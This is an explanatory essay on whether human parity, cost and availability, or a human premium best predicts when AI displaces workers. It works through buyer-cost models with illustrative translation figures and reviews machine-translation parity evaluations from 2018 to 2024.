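# Human parity, cost and availability as predictors of when AI replaces people

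## Two views of when AI takes over a human role

Artificial intelligence (AI) takes over a human role, wholly or in part, when people turn to a machine instead of a person. Economists, AI researchers and forecasters disagree about when this happens. Many forecasts assume that it happens once AI matches or beats people at the main skill of the role. Others expect it earlier, because many buyers will choose a machine that is cheap, instant and good enough while it is still worse than a skilled person. A third group doubts that even a much better machine will replace people in some roles.

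Chess and translation illustrate the disagreement. Chess programs overtook the best human players decades ago, but some people still play chess for a living. Machine translation was plainly worse than human translators around 2010, yet the number of translators almost stopped growing about then, and their pay began to fall relative to the average for the whole economy, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*.

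### What human parity means

Human parity is the point at which judges rate AI output as highly as the output of a specified group of people on a specified measure. Parity cannot be dated unless both the group and the measure are specified. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) evaluated a Microsoft translation system and defined parity in two ways. Informally, a machine reaches parity when a bilingual person judges its translation equivalent to a human one. The evaluation used a statistical definition, under which a machine reaches parity if its scores do not differ significantly from those of human translations. Bilingual judges read a source text and one candidate translation, and marked on a slider from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The team standardised and averaged the marks before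 testing for a significant difference. A machine that reaches parity in this sense can still make errors and is not necessarily better than people. Hassan and colleagues warned that a result on one set of news stories might not hold for other subjects or languages.

Whether a system has reached human parity depends on which people it is compared with. The same system that matched professional translators scored significantly higher than crowd workers, the non-professionals whom companies recruit online for small jobs. The result also depends on who judges the translations. In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), a reassessment of Microsoft's result, professional translators saw a wider gap between the human and machine versions than non-experts did, and the gap was significant on texts first written in Chinese. A small sample also makes parity easier to declare if the definition is based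 on significance. In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), the machine translations contained more faulty segments overall than the professionals' work, but the difference was not significant, which could mean either that there was no real difference or that the sample was too small to reveal one.

Parity also depends on the share of cases in which AI meets the standard. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models (AI systems that produce text) on examples of more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what workers do. The study included only tasks in which a language model could plausibly save time. People with experience of the job rated each answer from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see it. A 7 meant that the answer was usable without edits and met the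 minimum, an 8 that it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better. The models scored at least 7 in 60% of cases, at least 8 in 49.7% and 9 in 27%. Depending on the score required, one could truthfully say that AI had reached parity, that it had done so about half the time, or that it mostly had not. These figures are averages over older and newer models. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the share of the best models' answers that scored at least 7 rose from about 60% to 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025.

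Most claims of parity concern a role's salient dimension, the quality people most associate with the role and usually judge it by. This is playing strength for a chess player, accuracy for a translator, and safe, competent driving for a taxi driver. Buyers may also care about other qualities. A passenger may want help with a suitcase, and a law firm may want a translator who will take responsibility for a mistake in a contract. Tests of AI tend to measure the salient dimension because it is the easiest to agree on, so the date AI reaches parity on it may be weak evidence of how AI compares with people on the others.

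### Substitution, displacement and new use

Substitution happens when a buyer or user chooses AI for a task that a person would otherwise have done. For example, a shop owner who used to send product descriptions to a freelance translator might now paste them into a free app. Displacement is a fall in the human work, pay or time that goes into a role compared with a world without AI. If enough customers switch to the app, the translator is displaced because they get fewer orders or have to accept lower rates than they would have without it. A tourist who uses the same app to read a restaurant menu would never have hired a translator, so this is new use and displaces nobody. Figures for the number of people who use an AI service usually mix new use with substitution, so they are weak evidence of displacement.

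Displacement is hard to measure because nobody can observe the world without AI. AI can displace some translators even while their total number rises, if that number would otherwise have risen faster. Llanos-Paredes and Frey dealt with this by comparing 695 local labour markets in the United States that took up Google Translate to different degrees after its release as an app in 2010. Translator employment did worse where adoption was higher.

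Substitution can also leave a job largely intact. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* describes a job as a bundle of tasks and asks how cheaply a firm or customer can split one task off from the rest. If splitting is cheap, AI takes over that task and the human role narrows, but if it is expensive, the person still sells the whole service with AI's help and keeps most of the revenue. Travel agents' tasks were cheap to split off. Customers could search for flights and compare hotel rates online without an agent, and employment in the trade is now more than 60% below its peak in the dot-com years, though that decline also includes the effects of anything else that has happened to the trade since then.

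### The parity view

The parity view holds that AI displaces people in a role only after it matches or beats them on the dimension that matters. The best argument for it concerns buyers who already have a competent person doing the work. If they switch to something worse, they get more errors, spend more time checking, and face embarrassment when a mistake gets through. Until AI is as good as the person, they have reason to keep the person and provide AI as a tool. Buyers who do accept worse work may never have paid a professional, in which case their use of AI doesn't replace anyone.

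The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reasons this way about interpreters and translators. In its projections for 2025 to 2035, it says that AI and other computer tools are making translators more efficient, but that many of the jobs cannot be fully automated because in most cases computers cannot yet produce comparable work. It expects employment in the occupation to grow slightly, partly for this reason and partly because globalisation, a diverse population and video relay services for sign language should add demand.

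The word "entirely" is the weak step in the argument, because customers can buy fewer hours of a translator's work or pay less per page even if no machine can do the whole job. The Bureau itself describes post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's draft, as an ordinary part of the work. Its premise that machines fall short of human parity in most cases can also be disputed, but the parity that Hassan and colleagues reported in 2018 doesn't contradict it, because their result covered one kind of text in one language pair.

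Public opinion gives the parity view some support. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 US adults to rate occupations drawn from a list of 940, first with AI as it was and then with AI that did the job better and at lower cost. The share of occupations they supported automating rose from 30% to 58%, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. This suggests that people care how well AI does the job, but the second scenario changed quality and price together, so the survey cannot separate their effects. Approving of automation is also different from buying it.

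### The cost-and-availability view

On the cost-and-availability view, AI starts replacing people earlier, once it is good enough for some buyers and much cheaper, faster or easier to get. David Krueger, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, made this point to a committee of Canada's House of Commons on 2 February 2026 (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). Gabriel Hardy, a Conservative MP, asked whether managing AI and checking its work costs more than a well-trained employee. Krueger replied that at present it sometimes does, but that AI "doesn't have to do the job better" if it is much cheaper. Firms might then replace competent people with less competent AI on a large scale, which Krueger thought would be bad.

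The reasoning is that buyers differ in the lowest quality they will accept, and that above that level they also weigh price, speed and convenience. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) models a firm that gives a task to AI exactly when the full cost of acceptable output, including review and correction, is no higher than the cost of a person. Under this condition, the AI's first draft doesn't have to be as good as a person's.

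The blogger Dan Luu's main example in *AI doesn't have to be very good to displace humans* (2015) is the customer service phone tree, a recorded menu that callers work through by pressing keys. Luu calls phone trees terrible compared with the people they replaced, but they cost orders of magnitude less, and most companies adopted them anyway. He also argues that sceptics compare AI with an ideal human when the actual worker is often apathetic and stuck in a badly designed system, and he lists the 32 steps it took him to book an MRI scan through one such system. This second argument is compatible with the parity view, because it only lowers the standard that AI has to match. The phone tree example is harder to reconcile with that view, though Luu offers it from experience and gives no figures.

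Price is only one factor in whether people use AI. In *Where AI Provides Value* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders name four advantages that can lead people to use AI even where it is less accurate than a person: speed, scale, scope (the range of things one system can do) and sophistication (the number of factors it can weigh at once). Their example of scale is advertising, where a marketer can tailor a message well, but not for every user of every website. Much of what AI does at that scale is new work, since no firm ever employed people to choose each advertisement for each reader. Schneier and Sanders also think many customer service chatbots fail their test of where AI provides value, because companies like how well they scale while customers find that they make it harder to get help.

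That last point suggests that the cost-and-availability view should hold best when the person who pays is not the person who suffers from lower quality. Much worse machines can then replace people, as when a company chooses a phone tree and its callers put up with it. Someone who picks a therapist or decides which chess tournament to watch would experience the lower quality directly, so a low price has to outweigh that person's own preferences.

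### When parity may not be enough

The third position is that people will keep some roles even after AI is far better on the salient dimension, because buyers place extra value, called the human premium, on a person having done the work. In *What will be scarce?*, the Chicago economist Alex Imas gives the example of Starbucks. Coffee machines have existed for years, and the company had been automating its stores to raise its margins. It then decided this was a mistake, hired more baristas per store and began to undo the automation. Imas expects that as machines make ordinary goods cheap, people in rich countries will spend more on services such as teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality, where the person is part of what they are buying. He does not claim that workers' overall share of income will hold up. Adam Ozimek similarly observes, in the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics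 of the Human Touch*, that people still do many jobs that existing technology could have automated long ago.

Starbucks is a weaker example of a human premium than it looks, because the chief executive credited ceramic cups and good seats as well as handwritten notes. Customers may have missed a comfortable café more than they missed the barista. A human premium in the strict sense would persist even if a machine matched the person on every quality a customer can notice, including warmth. If customers return to people because the machine is brusque or unreliable, AI still falls short of parity on some dimension other than the salient one, and better AI could still displace the people. The survey by Friis and Riley comes closer to showing a strict premium, because opposition to AI as clergy, childcare workers and therapists did not change when the researchers described it as better and cheaper.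 These are stated opinions, though, and people do not always act on them.

The economist Pascual Restrepo gives a different reason why people might keep some work for good. As Fortune (2026) reports, he divides work into "bottleneck" tasks, which are essential to economic growth, and "supplementary" tasks, which are not, such as hospitality, design and customer support. He expects AI to take over all the bottleneck tasks. People may keep some supplementary tasks because the computing power needed to replicate them fully would be worth more elsewhere. This is a theoretical argument about a far more automated economy than today's, and it depends on cost. Cost can keep people in work that AI could do well, just as it can lead to their early replacement by a machine that does the work poorly.

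### Why the answer matters for forecasting

Forecasters usually date capability milestones by performance, for instance by the year AI passes a test or matches professionals on a set of tasks. Jobs and habits can change years before or after such a date, or not at all. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) treats exposure to AI, its adoption, the reassignment of tasks and changes in employment as separate stages. A firm may avoid using a capable system because of the consequences of errors, the risk to its reputation, or the difficulty of separating one task from a chain of supervision.

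The choice of quality bar can move a forecast by years. Mertens and colleagues found that AI's success rate at the lowest bar, minimally sufficient work, rose by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year. At that pace, the gap of about ten points between minimally sufficient and average-worker quality is roughly one year of progress, and the 33-point gap between minimally sufficient and superior work is three or four years. This estimate is rough because success at the higher bars may rise at a different speed. The researchers also treat the effect on workers as dependent on both adoption and capability.

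Krueger told the same committee that within a few years AI would be an extremely competitive replacement for most human labour. If progress is that fast, the time between a cheap, passable machine and a better one may be short in many roles, and the first two views would imply similar dates for replacement, though the dispute over the human premium would remain.

A forecast about one role does not predict total employment. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) describe how machines displace workers while new tasks raise the demand for labour, which is called the "reinstatement effect". A translator may lose work to AI in a decade when the economy as a whole adds jobs.

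The parity view would be weakened if AI clearly displaced people in a role where it was still worse on the salient dimension. The cost-and-availability view would be weakened if cheap, passable AI had been easy to get for years and the people in the role had lost nothing. The third position would be weakened if people valued having a human in a role but switched to AI anyway once it was good enough.

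## How cost, quality and human preference decide the switch

A single comparison can express all three positions. Suppose a buyer can get a piece of work from a person or from AI. The person charges a price P and makes a serious error with probability x, and a serious error costs the buyer L, so the person's errors cost xL on average. The AI route costs M, which includes any human checking and correction, and leaves a serious error in the finished work with probability y. Its full cost is therefore M + yL. H is the human premium, which may be zero. The buyer switches to AI when

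M + yL + H < P + xL

AI replaces the person if its full cost plus the premium the buyer gives up is less than the person's price plus the expected loss from the person's errors.

P includes the trouble of finding a person and waiting for them, so speed and availability affect the comparison. If a two-day wait would cost the buyer $300, a $200 job effectively costs $500. L includes only the losses that fall on the buyer, so a company with a phone tree can leave out most of its callers' wasted time.

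Acceptable quality is a separate limit, below which a buyer refuses the output at any price. A hospital might never hand out an unchecked translation of dosage instructions, even if a calculation of expected losses favoured it. For such a buyer, AI becomes an option only once y is low enough to meet that limit.

### An illustrative example

A buyer could have a 1,000-word text translated in three ways. The figures here are illustrative, not market rates. A human translator charges $200 and leaves a serious error in 2% of such texts. Post-editing machine output costs $100 and leaves one in 4%. Raw machine output costs almost nothing and leaves one in 10%. If the buyer places no premium on human work, the total cost of each option depends on how much a serious error would cost.

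| Cost of a serious error | Human translator | Post-editing | Raw machine output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $220 | $140 | $100 |
| $3,000 | $260 | $220 | $300 |
| $10,000 | $400 | $500 | $1,000 |

Post-editing costs $100 more per text than raw output and prevents errors in 6 texts out of 100, so the buyer pays about $1,667 for each error avoided. An unaided translator costs a further $100 per text and prevents errors in 2 more texts out of 100, or $5,000 for each additional error avoided. Raw output is therefore the best choice when an error costs less than $1,667, post-editing when it costs between $1,667 and $5,000, and an unaided translator when it costs more than $5,000.

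The machine in this example makes five times as many serious errors as the translator and still does all the low-stakes work. On medium-stakes texts, people keep some work but earn half as much per text. Translators might respond by cutting their price. At $150 a text, they would win every text on which an error costs more than $2,500, so competition from the machine would lower pay as well as eliminate jobs. Free output also attracts new users. Someone who values the translation at only $50 will use the raw version if an error would cost them less than $500.

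If the machine's error rate falls to 2%, the same as the translator's, raw output costs $200 less than the translator, however expensive an error is. Buyers who won't pay extra for human work then have no reason to hire an unaided translator. Human work could survive as post-editing if the editor brought the error rate below 2%. An editor who reduced it to 1% for $100 would be worth hiring whenever an error cost more than $10,000.

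Finally, suppose that the machine still matches the translator but the buyer would pay $250 extra for a text that a person wrote unaided. This premium exceeds the $200 price gap, so the buyer is better off with the translator by $50, whatever an error costs. If the machine made no errors, however, the buyer would be better off with it whenever an error cost more than $2,500, because the translator's 2% error rate would then cost the buyer more than $50. The buyer would still choose the translator over a flawless machine if the premium exceeded the price gap plus the expected cost of the translator's errors.

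### Where each view holds

Solving the comparison for the machine's error rate gives the point at which the buyer switches:

y < x + (P − M − H)/L

On the parity view, this point is close to x, the person's error rate. That is true when the stakes are very large relative to the saving. With a $200 saving and no premium, a buyer who would lose $100,000 from an error switches from the translator to raw output only when the machine's error rate falls below 2.2%, which is almost parity. A buyer who would lose $1,000 switches at 22%. The parity view is also true of any buyer who refuses work below the standard of the person they now employ.

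On the cost-and-availability view, the stakes are moderate and the saving from using a machine exceeds the premium people put on having a human do the work, so the switch comes while the machine's error rate, y, is still well above the person's, x. If the premium exceeds the saving, the switching point is below x, so the machine has to be more accurate than the person. The switching point may be below zero, and then no improvement in accuracy is enough.

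The three views can therefore all be right about different buyers in the same market. The dispute is about how much paid work comes from each group of buyers. Someone who expects parity to decide when AI replaces people has to believe that most of the money in a role comes from buyers with high stakes or strict standards.

### Small savings and "so-so" automation

The standard economic model of automation has a simpler condition, with no place for quality or preference. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, sets out this "task model", in which production consists of many narrow tasks and each task goes to whichever of labour and capital does it more cheaply. A firm automates when

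w/ψ > 1/(ψₖq)

Here w is the wage, ψ is how much a worker produces in an hour, ψₖ is how much one unit of machinery or software produces, and 1/q is what that unit costs. The left side is the labour cost of producing one unit of the task and the right side is the machine cost. This is the buyer's comparison when error rates are equal and there is no human premium. Restrepo treats people and machines as perfect substitutes within a task such as welding a car part, though he notes that some customers might prefer dealing with people. To keep the algebra simple, he also assumes that new machines are productive enough for firms to automate every task the machines can do. The model is therefore more useful for studying how automation affects wages than for predicting when it will happen.

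The size of the saving affects workers elsewhere in the economy. A machine that does for $9.50 what a worker did for $10 displaces as much labour as one that does it for $1, but it leaves buyers with little extra money to spend on things that other people make. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the $9.50 machine a "so-so" technology, and argue that such machines threaten employment and wages more than brilliant ones do. Marginal Revolution's *Beware the Mediocre Robots!* describes them as robots that are only slightly better than people.

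"Better" here means a lower total cost for the work. The same machine can be a so-so technology for one buyer and a very good one for another. In the translation example, a buyer who would lose $4,900 from a serious error has a total cost of $298 with the translator and $296 with post-editing. Switching to post-editing saves this buyer only $2 but halves the amount paid for human work. A buyer who would lose almost nothing from an error saves nearly $200 by using raw machine output.

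Firms sometimes adopt machines that save them little or nothing. Brown, in *The lure of 'so-so technology,' and how to avoid it*, reports four reasons that Acemoglu gives for this:

- Firms can push costs onto customers, who scan their own groceries or work through a phone menu. Airlines can do this because they face little competition in the United States.
- A firm may accept a tiny gain because it does not bear the social cost of displacing its workers.
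- Managers may believe hype. Acemoglu's example is Tesla's attempt to automate its California assembly plant fully, which caused delays and malfunctions and which Elon Musk later called a mistake.
- A firm may accept a poor return now in order to gather data and experience for later.

Cost-shifting fits the buyer's comparison because it makes L small for the firm even if the total harm is large. Hype fits less well, because a firm that underestimates y may replace people when an accurate comparison would have favoured keeping them, and may have to rehire them later.

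### What checking costs

A machine that costs almost nothing to run can still be expensive to use. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, a person completes a task in one hour at wage w, while the AI method needs computing power and v hours of human review and correction. The firm uses AI when

k ≤ γ(1 − v)w/pₓ

where k is the amount of computing the task requires, including failed attempts, γ is how efficiently the AI uses it, and pₓ is its price. Put simply, the computing bill must not exceed the wages that remain after paying for review. If the wage is $40 and review takes 15 minutes, the firm can spend up to $30 on computing. If review takes a full hour, AI isn't worth using even when computing is free. As computing gets cheaper, the decision comes to depend almost entirely on how long review takes.

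In this model, both methods produce the same accepted output, so the model covers post-editing but not buyers who are content with raw output. The condition also leaves out the one-off cost of fitting AI into a firm's systems, which would delay the switch further.

How much checking to do is itself a choice. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker who delegates a task also decides how carefully to verify the result, and redoes the task by hand after finding an error. The expected cost of redoing it is

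(1 − pₐ)φ(s)C

which is the probability that the AI is wrong, times the probability that a check at effort s catches the error, times the cost of doing the task by hand. If the AI is wrong 30% of the time, the check catches 80% of errors and the manual task costs $100, redoing work costs $24 on average, and a further 6% of tasks go out with an error. More careful checking raises M and lowers y. It also gets more expensive as it goes deeper, since a glance finds the obvious mistakes but the rest may require recalculation or an expert. One consequence is that a worker's results come to depend on how reliably they can check work, which may be a different skill from doing it well.

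### Replacing part of a task

AI can also displace work before parity by doing part of a task. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, model a firm that chooses how accurate a system to build and keeps people for whatever the system cannot finish. In their model, AI is worth adopting when

κ(a, Y) < δ · r(a) · wτY

The left side is the cost of building and running a system with accuracy a to handle Y decisions. On the right, wτY is the wage bill without AI, δ is the share of the task that this type of AI could in principle do, and r(a) is the fraction of that share that a system with accuracy a takes over from people. The system must cost less than the wages it saves. With a wage bill of $100,000, δ of 60% and r of 50%, that limit is $30,000.

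Li and colleagues calculate the fraction r by dividing the uncertainty that the AI removes by the uncertainty that a typical worker removes, up to a maximum of 1. For example, a radiologist begins with many possible findings on a scan and ends with a diagnosis. If AI narrows the list to a few, less of the work remains. Li and colleagues base this measure on psychological research in which people took longer to decide when they had more uncertainty to resolve. That research covers reaction times, reading and simple choices, so applying it to a whole workplace task is an extrapolation.

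Under this formula, r reaches 1 only if the AI is as accurate as the typical worker, so fully automating the AI's share requires parity by definition. Partial automation can begin far below parity and may stop before reaching it. Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so a firm stops improving the system once the next gain would cost more than the wages it would save. Parity could then be technically possible for decades without any firm finding it worth buying.

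Li and colleagues also explicitly assume parity. They model a system that matches human performance because, they argue, less capable systems are unlikely to be able to substitute for human workers. This assumption is reasonable for replacing a worker on the entire task, but it is too strict for displacement, since a system below parity reduces human hours in their own model. It also excludes buyers who would accept less accuracy than a typical worker provides.

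### Risks that accuracy does not remove

The condition in the paper by Banerjee and colleagues looks much like the buyer's comparison, but counts more than errors:

C′ + λR′ < C + λR

C′ and R′ are the cost and risk of using the AI, C and R are the cost and risk of using the person, and λ converts risk into money according to how cautious the organisation is. AI replaces the person only if it is cheaper once risk is included. If the person costs $200 and the AI costs $20, the person keeps the job if the AI's extra risk is valued at $180 or more.

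R′ is a weighted sum of three risks: unreliable output, legal or regulatory trouble, and reputational damage. Better accuracy reduces the first but may leave the others almost unchanged. A bank may keep human loan officers because a regulator wants someone to answer for decisions, and a retailer may keep human staff because its customers would resent a machine. The customers' human premium is then a reputational risk for the retailer, even if its managers do not care who does the work.

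Banerjee and colleagues prove that the switch from a given person to a given AI system is all or nothing, because whichever has the lower risk-adjusted cost should do the whole task. Replacement across an economy can still be gradual, since costs and risks differ between firms. The researchers also show that once AI alone is the cheapest option, it remains so if its risk-adjusted cost never rises, the human's does not change and switching costs are negligible. A firm that goes back to human staff has therefore either faced a change in those conditions or misjudged the costs.

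One of their results seems to imply that skilled workers are more exposed than unskilled ones, because pay rises with skill and an expensive worker is easier to undercut. But the calculation holds the worker's risk constant as skill rises, and skilled people usually earn more partly because they make fewer costly mistakes. If their risk falls enough as their pay rises, they are less exposed than unskilled workers.

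### Steps that go together

All of the conditions so far treat a task in isolation. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, consider work that consists of steps in a fixed order, such as finding data, analysing it and writing a report. For one step on its own, using AI is worthwhile when

tᴬ/q < tᴹ

where tᴹ is the time a person needs to do the step by hand, tᴬ is the time needed to instruct the AI and check one attempt, and q is the probability that an attempt succeeds. Dividing by q accounts for retries. If AI succeeds half the time, the worker has to prompt and check twice on average, so AI saves time only if one round takes less than half as long as doing the step by hand.

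If AI does several consecutive steps, the worker checks only the last one. The expected time is then the checking time for the final step divided by the product of all the success probabilities. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check AI once | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

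If each step is assigned separately, the person should do the first two and AI the third, for a total of 35.4 units of time. Giving all three to AI takes 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 units, so step 2 goes to AI even though the person is much better at it. Checking AI's work on step 1 would take as long as doing the step, so AI saves time there only if the worker skips the check, and the worker can skip it only if AI goes on to do step 2.

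The order of a job's steps can also keep AI from replacing people. In another of their examples, a workflow has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds of step alternate, the firm uses no AI, but if the two that AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI does both. The share of a job's steps that AI can do therefore does not fully predict how much of the job it will take over.

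These results assume that the worker notices every failure in the final output. In practice, a worker might not see a mistake in the data behind a well-written report, and would miss errors more often as chains got longer. Demirer and colleagues note that chaining is still worthwhile if each additional step adds a small checking cost, but this does not cover errors that no check catches. In data on occupations and business processes, they also find that AI is more likely to perform a step if it performs the neighbouring ones. This fits the theory, although neighbouring steps may also be alike in ways the data do not record.

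The theory implies that improvements in AI might change little for some time and then move several steps to AI at once, when a longer chain of AI steps becomes worthwhile. This complicates forecasting, because the date of the jump need not match the date AI reaches human parity on any of the steps.

### Fixing the test in advance

The view that parity predicts replacement cannot be proved wrong if its defenders wait until afterwards to choose which quality matters. If translators lose work while machines are less accurate, a defender can say that speed was what mattered and that machines had already matched people on it. If people keep watching human chess players long after machines have become stronger, a defender can say that spectators wanted drama, which machines still provide less well. Either explanation may be true, but a forecaster who learns which quality mattered only after the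 event could not have used it to make a prediction.

The other views have the same weakness. Someone who believes that cost decides the switch can explain any delay by pointing to hidden costs of checking the AI's work, and someone who believes in a human premium can infer one whenever a role survives. A fair test therefore requires deciding, before looking at the outcome, which dimension matters most, which people to compare AI with, and what evidence would show displacement.

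| Role | Salient dimension | Human comparison group | Where displacement would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Accuracy and fluency, as professionals judge them | Professional translators | Employment, hours and pay |
| Chess | Playing strength | The best players | Professionals' prize money and other chess income |
| Customer service | Problems resolved and customer satisfaction | Human agents who handle similar enquiries | Agents' jobs and hours per enquiry |
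| Art | Preference when people do not know who made the work | Professional artists and musicians | Commissions, prices and royalties |
| Companionship | Feeling understood and less lonely | Another person the user could talk to | Time with other people and use of paid support |

Judges of art must not know who made each work, or their ratings will mix its quality with the human premium. Separating the two is also useful in companionship, where people may feel less understood once they learn that a machine wrote the reply.

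Three dates matter for each role: when cheap and usable AI became easy to get, when AI reached parity, and when displacement began. Parity is usually a range of dates, from the first sound evidence of parity on one kind of work to the point when such evidence covers most of the work people are paid for. Dating displacement requires a comparison with less affected jobs, places or people. A company's announcement that it is replacing staff with AI is weaker evidence, because the company may have wanted to cut jobs anyway.

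On the parity view, AI displaces people *only after* it reaches human parity. Displacement counts against this view if it begins before the earliest parity date and supports it if it begins only afterwards, especially if buyers had been able to get cheap AI for years. The view is still consistent with AI reaching parity and nobody losing work. Forecasters who use parity to predict when AI will replace people need the stronger claim that displacement follows soon after parity. Ten years of stable human work after parity would be good evidence against that claim.

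On the cost-and-availability view, displacement should begin after AI becomes cheap but before it reaches human parity. It should start with buyers for whom errors do little harm and firms whose customers bear the consequences of errors. If AI has been easy to access for five years and workers have had no measurable losses, that is strong evidence against the view. Researchers need to measure the AI's price and the time people spend checking its work directly, because inferring them from buyers' reluctance to switch would make it possible to explain away any lack of displacement.

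The third position gains support if people keep their work after AI becomes both better and cheaper, and if buyers pay more for the human version instead of only saying they prefer it.

If a firm replaces its staff with AI before parity and rehires them a year later because the AI's errors proved expensive, the early displacement is evidence against the parity view. But the firm also found that the full cost of AI was higher than it had thought, so the episode does not show that the AI was good enough for the work.

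If cheap AI and parity arrive almost together, as may happen more often now that AI improves so quickly, dates cannot show which one led buyers to switch. The order in which buyers switch is then better evidence. If low-stakes buyers switch first and high-stakes buyers follow as error rates fall, cost and quality both matter, as the buyer's comparison predicts. If buyers with very different stakes all wait until AI matches a professional and then switch together, the parity view explains the switch better.

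## When machine translation matched professional translators

In March 2018, Hassan and colleagues claimed that a Microsoft system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. The system pooled candidate translations from nine models and chose the most promising one for each sentence. The test texts came from the 2017 contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual event at which companies and research groups translate the same unseen texts and people score the results. Bilingual crowd workers judged the translations one sentence at a time, in random order. Three workers scored each sentence, and the researchers planted damaged translations to catch anyone not reading carefully.

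Microsoft's best version averaged 69.0 out of 100, which was not significantly different from the 68.5 for a translation that professionals had made from scratch. A version that people made by correcting Google Translate's output averaged 67.3, and the contest's original human translation, which contained known errors, averaged 62.1. If Microsoft had compared its system only with that original translation, it could have reported that the machine was better than people. The services available to the public scored much lower, with 56.0 for Microsoft Translator and 54.1 for Google Translate. Even if the claim had held up, it would have applied to a research system and not to the product that customers used.

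### Professionals reading whole articles

The claim did not hold up. One problem was that about half of the Chinese sentences had started out in English, and the contest's organisers had paid people to translate them into Chinese. Translated prose tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate, and the sentences first written in Chinese did have a more varied vocabulary. *Attaining the Unattainable?* found that the human translation was better than the machine's on texts first written in Chinese, but found no statistically significant difference on the sentences that began as English. The crowd workers' own marks had shown a similar pattern, with the human translation about 5 points out of 100 ahead on sentences first written in Chinese.

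Showing raters one sentence at a time also hid mistakes. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), Läubli, Castilho and colleagues asked professional translators to choose the more accurate of two translations, one by Microsoft's system and one by a person, without knowing which was which. When they saw isolated sentences, they chose the machine 49.5% of the time and the human 41.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. When they saw whole articles, they chose the machine 37% of the time and the human 52%. In one article, the machine gave a Hong Kong festival two different names in consecutive sentences, the second time calling it the "Python Cultural Festival", which a rater who saw only that sentence would have little reason to mark as wrong.

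Native English speakers who judged only fluency preferred the human translation in both conditions. In a sample of 150 sentences, 79% of the machine translations contained at least one error, compared with 54% of the human translations.

Läubli and colleagues also bought a second professional translation, which the agency had edited heavily to make it read well. It left out more of the meaning than the first, and 69% of its sentences contained an error. The raters had no significant preference between this version and the machine's on accuracy, so Microsoft's system had matched one professional translation on that measure while trailing the other.

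These experiments used only a few raters, and a single bilingual researcher counted the errors. But the WMT contests gave a similar result on a larger scale. In 2018, a machine's English-to-Czech translation scored significantly higher than the human one, though the organisers warned against treating this as parity. In 2019, when the contest used only original source texts and let raters see the surrounding document, the human translation scored significantly higher than the same machine's.

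### The contests from 2022 to 2024

WMT organisers commission a human translation of each test text, called a reference. In some contests, raters mark the reference the same way as the machine translations. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, collected the results of the contests in which annotators labelled every error by type and severity.

| Year | Translation | Place of the human reference |
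|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German | 1st and 3rd of 16 (two references) |
| 2022 | English to Russian | 1st of 16 |
| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1st of 13 |
| 2023 | English to German | 1st of 13 |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1st of 13 |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12th of 16 |
| 2024 | English to German | 6th and 9th of 19 (two references) |
| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8th of 15 |
| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 |

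People came first in five of the six contests in 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three in 2024. English to German gives the clearest comparison because it is the only language pair in all three years, and people lost first place there between 2023 and 2024. The one earlier exception, Chinese to English in 2023, probably reflects a poor human reference translation, since people beat every machine in that year's other two contests.

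A human translation can lose first place without being worse than the machine translations. If 19 equally good entries compete, each has only about a 5% chance of winning, so a human who is as good as the machines will usually finish near the middle. The German and Spanish results fit this pattern. In Japanese to Chinese, only one machine finished above the human, and with 14 competing, one might have done so by luck. Annotators also found errors in 19% to 87% of the segments in the human reference translations, depending on the language pair. A segment is a passage of roughly a paragraph or less.

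### Raters with more time

The 2018 result was overturned when better-qualified people checked it more carefully, so the 2024 results needed the same check. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) checked the 2024 English-to-Russian contest in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*. They recruited 13 professional translators through tests and interviews to rate 497 segments in eight versions, one by a human and seven by the top-rated machines. The professionals spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each version of a segment, compared with 34 seconds in the original contest, and found about seven times as many errors.

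They gave separate marks out of 100 for accuracy (faithfulness to the source) and fluency (how correct and natural the Russian was). The three best versions included one from Dubformer, a company that entered the contest, and one from Claude 3.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic. The three scored as follows.

| Version | Accuracy | Fluency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 80.8 | 87.1 | 83.9 |
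| Dubformer | 83.7 | 84.1 | 83.9 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.4 | 78.8 | 80.6 |

Popov and colleagues conclude that the best machines may have passed people on accuracy but still trail them on fluency. Which is better overall depends on how much weight fluency gets. The human translator and Dubformer are level on the average of their accuracy and fluency scores, but the standard contest formula, which counts errors and penalises major ones heavily, puts Dubformer first and the human third. A client might prefer the machine for a faithful translation of a news report and the person for an advertisement that needs to sound natural in Russian.

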